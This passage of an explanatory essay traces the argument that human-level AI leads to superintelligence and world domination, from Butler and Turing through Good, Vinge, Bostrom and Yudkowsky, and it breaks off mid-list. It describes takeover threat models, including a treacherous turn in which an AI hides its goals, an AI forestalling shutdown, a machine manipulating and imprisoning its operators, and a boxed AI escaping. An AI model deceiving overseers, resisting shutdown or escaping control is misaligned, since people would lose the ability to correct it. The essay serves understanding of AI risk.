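# Human-level AI and world domination: the early argument, its influence and what replaced it

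## What did the early argument about AI and world domination say?

From the 1950s to the 2010s, most writers who feared a worldwide disaster from artificial intelligence (AI) made the same argument: machines would reach human ability and quickly pass it, and the first machine to do so, or its owners, would control the world. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing raised the prospect of machines taking control. In 1965 I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague in code-breaking, described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, later developed the idea at length. Its best-known version is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

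The authors differed over details, but their reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. AI reaches human level.
2. It soon goes far beyond human level.
3. One system or project gains a large lead over all the others.
4. That lead is enough to control the world.
5. The winner's goals are unlikely to be what people want, so the likely result is an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made nearly all of this argument in a few pages. He thought AI might go from roughly human-level to vastly superior in "days rather than years", and that the first vastly superior machine would quite possibly have no rival. It could then bring about almost any outcome it aimed at and defeat any attempt to stop it. If its programmers had mistakenly given it the sole goal of making paperclips, it would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space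 into paperclip factories.

Each step assumes the earlier ones, so the probability that all five hold is the product of their conditional probabilities. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before, the conclusion is about 33% likely. If each is 50% likely, the conclusion is about 3% likely. Bostrom did not claim certainty. He held that the prospect would deserve the most serious study even if its probability were only moderately small, so a person can doubt several of the steps and still think the argument worth acting on.

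### Steps 1 and 2: reaching human level and passing it

Human-level AI is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a capable human can. Such a system could take over the work of an accountant, then of a chemist, and learn each job about as well as a person would. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. The expert surveys that Bostrom reported in 2014 defined human-level AI similarly, as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

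Some of the researchers whose interviews Bostrom drew on thought the notion of a "human level" ill-defined, with good reason. To replace a person, a machine needs adequate ability at every part of the job, and by the time its weakest skill is good enough, its other skills may be far better than human. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, gives the example of self-driving cars in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another name for roughly human-level AI). By the time such cars are safe enough to drive everywhere, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles. The first machine to match humans at everything would therefore already exceed them at many things. Early writers mostly passed over this complication and treated human level as a single point that AI would reach and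 then pass.

Beyond that point lies superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect that far surpasses the most brilliant people at almost everything, from making scientific discoveries to judging wisely and dealing with others. A single machine that did better research than any biologist and negotiated better than any diplomat would be closer to it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was far from it because it was good only at chess. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not single intellects, and they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

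Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom sorted takeoffs into fast ones, which last minutes to days, moderate ones, which last months or years, and slow ones, which last decades or centuries, as the researcher Katja Grace relates in *Superintelligence 6*, part of a 2014 reading guide to his book. The main reason for expecting speed was that AIs that can do research can help build better AIs. The experts in Bostrom's surveys were more cautious. Their combined estimates gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. Those figures made a takeoff of days improbable, though Bostrom thought an early arrival more likely than the experts did.

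### Step 3: a lead over everyone else

Many projects might take off together, so a fast takeoff does not by itself produce a winner, but it does magnify small differences in timing. Suppose one project is a month behind another on the same path, a gap that means little in most industries. The leader is about 6% ahead if the ability of their systems doubles every year, but ahead by a factor of about a billion if it doubles every day.

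The other route to a large lead is a discontinuity, a jump in capability far above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures such jumps in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress made in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. On this measure, nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of about 2,000 years in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean.

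Discontinuity and takeoff speed are easy to confuse. An intelligence explosion in which each improvement comes a little sooner than the last is not strictly a discontinuity, though AI Impacts acknowledges that a fast enough one would look much the same to observers. The practical effect on step 3 is also similar, because either way the rest of the world has no time to catch up.

### AI against humans, and the leading AI against the next best

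Discussions of "AI overtaking us" often confuse AI's lead over humans with the most capable AI's lead over its closest competitor. Either lead can change without the other. For example, every AI in the world might be far more capable than any person while the top ten systems remained about equal.

Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, in the abstract of *Superintelligence*, concerns the gap in ability between AI and humans. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and the fate of people might come to depend on machines in the same way. Gorillas are at our mercy because of the gap between the two species, even though no single person or country dominates the rest of humanity, and rivalry among humans has not returned control to them.

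Step 3 depends on the other comparison, between the leading project and its rivals, because a project cannot dominate the world while rivals nearly as strong oppose it. Chess shows that a large lead over humans need not come with a large lead over rivals, since machines left human players behind without any one program leaping far ahead of the trend. Programs passed the human champion in 1997 and have kept improving, yet AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018.

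The distinction also separates the early argument from many later ones, which need only a gap between AIs and humans. According to a reader's summary posted under the researcher Tom Adamczewski's essay *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), world domination by one system depends on the difference between the most intelligent agent and the next, whereas people could lose control of the future to AIs in general merely because of the difference between AIs and humans.

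### Step 4: from a lead to control of the world

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers looked for historical examples. One proposed the American monopoly on atomic bombs just after 1945, which a government without scruples might have used to rule the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have defeated it. The disagreement shows how large the lead would have to be. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the winner may also have to be safe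 from attack.

The same readers tried to estimate how large the lead would have to be. One estimate they debated was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A participant objected that the team need not outweigh the entire economy, and that superiority over the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but without rapid change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Step 4 therefore depends heavily on how large a lead steps 2 and 3 have already produced.

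In the Oxford Martin School interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom responded to the objection that people could turn the machine off. He said a superintelligent agent could presumably foresee the attempt and take precautions. He added that even systems with no will of their own, such as the internet, can be hard to switch off.

If the holder of a decisive strategic advantage uses it, the result is a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to ward off every threat to its supremacy and effectively control major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart. Bostrom thought a good singleton might end arms races and solve other problems that separate states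 cannot. The opposite is a multipolar outcome, in which many AI systems or their owners hold power and none dominates. A government could hold the means of world domination and decline to use them, so the early argument holds only if the winner is willing as well as able to dominate.

### Step 5: why the winner's goals would be wrong

The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives a simple example of failure, in which someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns the whole solar system into a computer to work out the answer, killing everyone, including the person who asked.

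*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction of the book, gives two reasons why a superintelligence could have ruinous goals. First, a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a superintelligence need not share human values. Second, almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources, and people live among those resources and depend on them. These reasons do not show that a superintelligence probably would have ruinous goals, because its designers are trying to give it good ones. To reach that conclusion, the argument must also claim that designers will tend to fail and will not get a second try.

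People get no second try largely because of the sudden jump. Bostrom described a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win, so good behaviour in tests is no evidence of good goals. His example, in an excerpt from the book titled *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, is a machine whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do that only by being helpful and making money. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better, and it may hide the idea until nobody can resist.

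Adamczewski argues that the whole pattern relies on a discontinuity. If AI improved gradually, less capable systems would presumably try to deceive people and fail, and their makers would learn from it. A sudden jump would remove these warnings. The assumption of a jump therefore supports step 5 as well as step 3, and a reader who rejects it has reason to think both less likely.

Existential catastrophe, the last term in the argument, covers human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom did not count a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, horrible as it would be, because humanity could recover and the loss would not be permanent. *Existential risk*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction.

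### A machine or its owners

The five steps leave open who wins. The winner may be a machine acting for itself, like the paperclip maker, or the people who own the machine and use it as a tool. Early writers concentrated on the machine, but they knew of the other danger. In 2003 Bostrom warned that the developers of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves or whoever had commissioned it. In 2005 he described a state, an elite group or an individual using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources.

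Steps 1 to 4 are the same whether the machine acts for itself or for its owners, but the cause of disaster in step 5 is different. A machine acting for itself is dangerous because its makers failed to solve the alignment problem, whereas owners are dangerous when they have solved it well enough that the machine obeys them. Making AI obedient therefore protects people from the machine but can also give a would-be dictator a more reliable tool. The two cases can also overlap, when owners try to rule through a machine that plans to get rid of them.

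### Where later reasoning departs

Later arguments about AI catastrophe usually keep step 1 and drop or weaken step 2, 3 or 4. AI may pass human ability over years or decades, with plenty of notice. Several companies or countries may stay close together throughout, so that no system is ever without rivals. In some versions nobody seizes control, and the harm comes about in other ways. An argument without these steps relies on fewer doubtful claims, but it also lacks the early argument's explanation of why people could not notice and correct a mistake, and it needs another.

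## Who first argued that machines would overtake people and take control?

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, predicted in 1863 that machines would come to rule the world. Alan Turing made the same prediction about computers in 1951 and expected it to come true much sooner. Neither set out all five steps of the early argument. I. J. Good later explained why machines might improve explosively (step 2), and writers on the Cold War explained why one country might use them to dominate the rest (steps 3 and 4). In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser (as lukeprog, 2012) listed the main ideas up to 1993 and concluded that they had developed gradually over many decades as they passed from person to person.

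### Butler and Turing

Butler published *Darwin among the Machines* four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves and act on their own. He thought this power would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Butler predicted that machines would eventually hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and he recommended destroying all machines immediately.

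Butler's argument includes step 1, since his machines eventually surpass people, and the loss of control at the end of step 4. It lacks step 2, because he expected the process to take ages, and step 3, because the machines win as a group and none leads the others. He didn't need step 5 either, since people lose because they are less capable, whatever the machines' goals are.

Turing gave his version in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester. He argued that once machines began to think, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should therefore expect machines to take control at some stage, and referred listeners to *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler had developed his idea.

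Turing expected machines to overtake people in a short time, where Butler had expected it to take ages. His argument therefore includes steps 1 and 2 and the final loss of control. He still did not describe a leading machine or argue that the machines' goals would be bad. In another 1951 broadcast, he was less sure that people would lose. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him as allowing that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. Turing thought that even then the human species would feel greatly humbled.

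The idea of machine rule itself was already familiar to the public. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, newspapers in the mid-1940s responded to the first "electronic brains" by warning that such machines could take control. Fiction writers had gone further. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill everyone except a single survivor. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to serve people and protect them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Williamson's story, which appeared four years before Turing's talk, is a clear example of step 5, in which machines follow a well-meant goal to a result nobody wanted.

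### Good and the intelligence explosion

Good and Turing had discussed intelligent machines while they worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, according to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a book by the documentary maker James Barrat. Good contributed a mechanism for step 2. In December 1958 he lectured at an IBM laboratory in New York State, mainly on perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network. IBM printed the lecture as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). In it he said that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He said people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled the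 matter, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) described the route in more detail. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but spending slightly more again would produce one with the potential of a baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance far faster than ever before.

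Good also hoped that the process would end with a single machine under the control of the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines might meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves, which he called a possible route to world government. The result would be a singleton, which Good described more than forty years before Bostrom's paper on the subject. It would come about by merger, so neither machine would need the large lead of step 3 or have to overpower the other.

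The best-known version of his argument came three years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

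Much of this follows from the definition, since a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. The size and timing of the improvements do not follow from it. The definition also describes a machine already far above human level, so Good needed a separate reason to think that people would get that far. He gave one in reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that building a machine with the intelligence of a man would be pointless because it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence by spending twice as much.

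The condition about docility is a problem because people who rely on the machine to learn how to control it must trust it before they know how. Barrat notes that writers who quote the passage almost always leave this condition out. They also leave out the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Barrat connects that sentence with the nuclear arms race and the other dangers of the time, which Good hoped better thinking could save people from.

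Good was less confident about the outcome than the paper's opening suggests. He put the value of the machine at perhaps a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and in 1962 he had guessed 1978. Both dates passed without one. The 1965 paper contains steps 1 and 2 of the five steps. Good also made success conditional on the machine's goals, but he did not predict that those goals would be wrong. He wrote of the "first" ultraintelligent machine but did not argue that it would outrun its rivals or take over the world.

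Good came closer to step 4 in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). He still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and he proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He also discussed switching off the power, which Turing had mentioned as a possible safeguard. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes at length, Good answered that the machine could recommend its own operators, recommend good pay for them, and select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. It could make its opponents ridiculous by calling them "Ludditeniks", and if necessary imprison or execute them later. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians.

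In this account the machine gains control mainly through advice that people accept. It needs no new weapon, and Good did not say that it needs a lead over other machines, so step 3 is still missing. He also considered what would follow if machines outlived humanity. He thought their society would be pointless if they were not conscious, but still preferable to human societies in which most people live in misery.

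### Who was listening

Good found it curious in 1965 that people so seldom made his point about an intelligence explosion outside science fiction. Computing specialists did know the stories, since *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey in a computing magazine of December 1962, covers machine domination as a theme. Good's argument reached a far larger readership in 1968, when the novelist Arthur C. Clarke retold it in *The Mind of the Machine*, published in Playboy. Clarke expected a chain reaction in which each new generation of computers might last only a few months. He added that very few, if any, studies of the social effects of computers had yet addressed whether people could keep control.

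So the idea of an intelligence explosion was not obscure, but few researchers followed it up. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's claim about survival and added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant. Good's 1970 paper had less effect. It drew some notice for what it revealed about his secret war work, but apparently no article cited its discussion of superintelligence until 2012.

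Good later became more pessimistic. His assistant Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a short biography that Good had written of himself for an award ceremony in 1998, where nobody read it aloud. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and said he now suspected that the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought people could not prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, and he compared people to lemmings. By 1998 he had changed his mind about which outcome was likelier, but Barrat goes too far in calling this a U-turn, since Good had already written of extermination in 1959 and of executions in 1970.

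### World domination by a country

Others had started from that rivalry, including the British writer C. Maxwell Cade, whose 1966 argument Muehlhauser also quotes. Cade thought that building a machine of superhuman intelligence would take a major national effort, and that a country that built one would want to use it for its most important decisions. Restricting the machine's information would make its decisions worse, but not restricting it would in effect surrender the government to the machine. Yet a country led by such a machine would quickly come to dominate the world, so the other major countries would have to surrender control to machines of their own or submit to countries that had. Cade expected this to end with a single authority ruling the whole Earth.

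Cade is the earliest author on Muehlhauser's list to argue for steps 3 and 4. He assumed a superhuman machine but did not need an intelligence explosion, because the country's advantage comes from better decisions. He also did not need step 5, because he saw the dictatorship itself as the disaster. His reasoning is weakest at step 3, since competition explains why every major country would install a machine government but not why one of those governments would then defeat the others.

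In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, published the same year, the machine rules for itself. The United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of them improves itself until it can take control of the planet. The American computer already commands its country's nuclear missiles, so it can force people to obey without inventing a new weapon. It also links up with its Soviet counterpart, much as Good had imagined in 1962, though with a far worse result. The plot contains nearly the whole argument but gives little reason to think the events likely. Thomas J. Ryan added deception in *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a program fakes its own death to gather strength in secret. Muehlhauser counts this as an early example of a treacherous turn.

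The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described a more specific source of military power. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about nanotechnology, particularly "assemblers", machines that would build things from molecules and could copy themselves. Drexler warned that a state that achieved this breakthrough could create a decisive military force with unprecedented speed. Rapid copying would magnify a modest head start, as a fast takeoff would. This gives steps 3 and 4 a physical basis that Cade's version lacked. But the argument depends on whether such machines are practical. In the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) no longer saw any need for tiny self-copying machines and favoured desktop-sized factories.

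Drexler feared what governments would do with this power, a danger that later writers on states and AI took up. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) reports Drexler's remark that governments with such technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. Drexler was more hopeful about the machines themselves. He expected superhuman intelligence in the near future but argued that people could confine it, examine its results and use them safely.

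### Moravec and Vinge

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that machines could endanger humanity without exceeding human level. In passages from *Mind Children* (1988) that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that machines "merely as clever as human beings" would have enormous competitive advantages, and that intelligent machines therefore threatened human existence. His argument goes from step 1 to displacement without an intelligence explosion, a leading machine or a seizure of power. Moravec still wanted to press ahead, because he thought a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would strike sooner or later, and a larger and more competent culture would have a better chance of surviving it. Good had opened his 1965 paper with a similar thought, but about the survival of man rather than of a culture.

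Vinge presented his paper in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", a point beyond which people's existing models of the world would no longer apply. The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word for the effect of ever faster technological progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. He thought it might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain.

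Vinge expected the change to be fast because greater intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence. He compared this with the advantage people have over natural selection, which tests a new design by letting animals live or die. People can test an idea in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests at much higher speeds would leave people similarly far behind. Vinge thought the decisive step might surprise even the researchers who took it, because they might believe they were only adjusting some parameters. The human era might be over within a month or two of that step, or even a day or two.

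Vinge thought Drexler's plan to confine the machines would not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited ways to communicate with masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Over several such years, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely find a way to escape. This prisoner has only a human mind running quickly, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". A "strongly" superhuman mind would differ from a human one as a human mind differs from a dog's, and a thousand years of fast thinking would not give a dog human insight.

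The comparison depends on the masters continuing to talk to the prisoner and act on what they hear. People could refuse to do this with a machine, but they would then get little use from it, and Vinge doubted that competitors would accept that limit. He similarly argued that any built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than an unrestricted version, so competition would favour the more dangerous one.

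Vinge thought a ban would fail for a similar reason. Even if every government understood the threat and deeply feared it, he argued, work would continue because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Forbidding such advances, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He assumed that a government could not rely on its rivals to keep to a ban, and did not discuss how governments might check on each other.

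Vinge made the first two of the five steps in full. He used competition to explain why nobody would stop, but did not argue that one competitor would gain a large lead and rule the world, so steps 3 and 4 are missing. He thought the outcome could be "pretty bad" and that human extinction was possible, but he gave no detailed argument that the machines would have the wrong goals. He only denied that such a machine would be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge complained that Good had not pursued this disturbing consequence of the explosion. The complaint fits Good's 1965 paper better than his 1970 one, in which the machine imprisons its opponents. Vinge also warned that making individual people more intelligent could create "a rather sinister elite".

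Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open in late 2026. He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising such things within thirty years. Vinge also wrote that the forecast might fail if single neurons did far more computing than most people believed. A minority suspected this at a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, where most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, the largest computers might be ten billion times too weak, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work needed to continue it.

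## Why did they expect machines to pass human level quickly?

Their main reason was Good's argument that a machine that can do research can help build a better machine. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the Australian philosopher David Chalmers developed this idea into arguments precise enough for critics to test. Most of the disagreement is about whether AIs would get better at AI research fast enough to make up for its growing difficulty. As of late 2026, the best estimates don't settle this.

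### When would computers match the brain?

Bostrom began with hardware. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom multiplied four rough figures. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each neuron has about 5,000 connections, each connection carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal contains perhaps 5 bits:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise.

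Hans Moravec had reached a lower figure by another method. He started with the retina, a part of the nervous system whose job engineers already knew how to program. He estimated the computing power of an average neuron by comparing the retina with the computing that robots needed to detect edges in an image. Scaled up to the whole brain, this came to 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 1,000 for each neuron.

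The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, about six doublings short of Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴. Computer power was then doubling every 12 to 18 months, a pattern known as Moore's law, and Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008. The higher figure was about 17 doublings away, which gave 2015 or 2024. (Those dates fit the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷, and the rounded figure would make them a year or two earlier.) Bostrom allowed up to another ten years before AI researchers could use such machines.

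The hardware arrived on time. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, well above Moravec's estimate, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. The software was still missing. Bostrom had expected programmers to copy the brain's basic methods of learning, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough for this by about 2012. He was hopeful because the brain seems to rely on a few general learning rules. In one experiment, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that part learned to respond to visual features.

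In 2008 Bostrom added that he had made the case for superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was a case against it. Weighing both, he put the probability below 50%.

### Why the gap would be short

Besides AIs improving AIs, Bostrom gave three reasons to expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI. Even if nobody improved its software, an AI would think faster each time its owners moved it to faster chips. Once one AI had mastered a field, others could load its program and immediately perform equally well. Finally, improvements to AI would become so valuable that funding would rise.

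Faster chips alone would take years to carry machines far past human level. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, assumed that speed would double every two years and calculated that machines could think more than a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years of reaching human level (seven doublings, or a factor of 128). That would be a huge change, but much slower than a takeoff of days, and the result would still be an ordinary mind, only running very fast.

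A university needs years to train a second chemist, but a project with one expert AI chemist could make a thousand copies as soon as it had the chips to run them. Copying spreads the best existing skill but doesn't improve on it, so a takeoff of days or weeks depends mainly on AIs improving AIs. Bostrom wrote in 2000 that returns might diminish once researchers had made the easy improvements, and that there seemed to be "no clear way of predicting which way it will go".

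Some writers argued that AIs would design faster chips, which would in turn speed up the AIs. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) credits this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. The argument assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. When AIs as fast as people take over the design, the next doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the following doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) add up to four years, within which speed would rise beyond any limit.

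Chalmers points out that the laws of physics would stop this somewhere, though perhaps far above human level. Manufacturing is an earlier obstacle. The series includes only the time designers spend thinking, but companies must also build factories and make the chips, and faster thinking does not speed up that work as much. Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete and stopped relying on hardware trends.

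In 2008 Yudkowsky gave a reason that doesn't depend on AI progress accelerating. People tend to place the "village idiot" and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. On a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and minds far beyond Einstein's, the two are almost at the same point. An AI that improved steadily along this wider scale might take many years to reach the village idiot and then pass Einstein soon afterwards. This would explain why AI might spend little time near human level, but it doesn't show that AI would keep improving at the same pace there, or how far it would go afterwards.

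### Yudkowsky's question about returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thought the central unknown was the return on "cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its intelligence to get more computing power or better algorithms, which make it more intelligent. The unknown is whether each round of reinvestment produces enough to make a larger round possible.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile of uranium and graphite could split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grew if each neutron led on average to more than one new neutron, and died away if it led to fewer. In Fermi's pile the average was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of fission products, and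 this delay kept the growth slow enough to control. If the immediate neutrons alone had averaged 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. A tiny difference in how much each step of a process produces, or in how soon, can therefore determine whether the process is controllable or explosive. Yudkowsky did not claim that intelligence works like uranium, and he stressed that nobody understood intelligence as well as Fermi understood neutrons.

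He then described three possible futures:

- **Return below one.** Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each further gain, so that doubling the result means squaring the effort. AI research would then peter out. Engineers might build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it would find the easy discoveries already made, and a million copies would achieve little more than one.
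- **Return slightly above one.** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, although many clever people have been reinvesting their discoveries all that time. AI might simply speed this up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted an economy that doubled in somewhere between a month and a year.
- **Return far above one.** People have never been able to spend the profits of science on larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could rewrite its own software or obtain many more computers without waiting for new chip factories, so its growth might be much steeper than anything in human history.

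Yudkowsky favoured a return far above one. He argued that evolution had not needed ever longer periods to produce further gains in intelligence, since the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this argument was greatly oversimplified. Its evidence also comes from natural selection, and engineers may find different steps easy or hard.

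### Bostrom's formula, with numbers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the same question as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed for one more unit of improvement. People supply nearly all the effort at first, but a sufficiently capable system adds its own, so the total effort grows as the system improves. If recalcitrance also stays low, the result is an intelligence explosion.

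Bostrom had several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that a machine's intelligence would be easy to increase. If researchers first reached human level by copying a brain into a computer, for instance, they might quickly find ways to simplify the copy and run it faster. An AI could also learn from far more text, such as the whole Library of Congress. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) accepts that such gains are plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom himself conceded that improvements to copied brains might soon bring diminishing returns.

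How much depends on this can be shown with a simple equation:

dI/dt = c·Iᵖ

Here I is the system's intelligence, dI/dt is the rate at which it improves, and c sets the initial pace. The exponent p depends on how effort and recalcitrance, the two parts of Bostrom's fraction, change. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence, p is 1 when recalcitrance stays constant, below 1 when it rises, and above 1 when it falls. Every case in the table starts at I = 1, with c = 1 per year.

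| p | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 months | 4.3 years | 61 years |
| 0.9 | 9 months | 2.6 years | 10 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 2.3 years | 7 years |
| 1.1 | 8 months | 2.1 years | 5 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 11 months | just under 12 months |

Growth is exponential when p is 1. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity after a finite time, which is one year if p is 2 and ten years if p is 1.1. In reality, some limit would stop the growth before then. Doublings also get faster in Bostrom's own illustration. According to Thorstad, intelligence in that model doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

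The first doubling takes between six and ten months in every row, but a thousandfold gain takes anywhere from one year to sixty-one, so someone who saw only the start could hardly tell which row they were in. Raising p from just below 1 to just above it makes little practical difference by itself, since a thousandfold gain takes ten years at 0.9 and five at 1.1. A takeoff lasting days would need p well above 1, a much faster initial pace, or both.

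The equation also works only if intelligence has a natural unit, and Bostrom did not supply one. The choice of unit matters because growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on a logarithmic one. Chalmers accepts that his own argument would fail on some scales, but replies that the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by a much more intelligent system.

### Chalmers's argument and its critics

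Chalmers set out the reasoning as three premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
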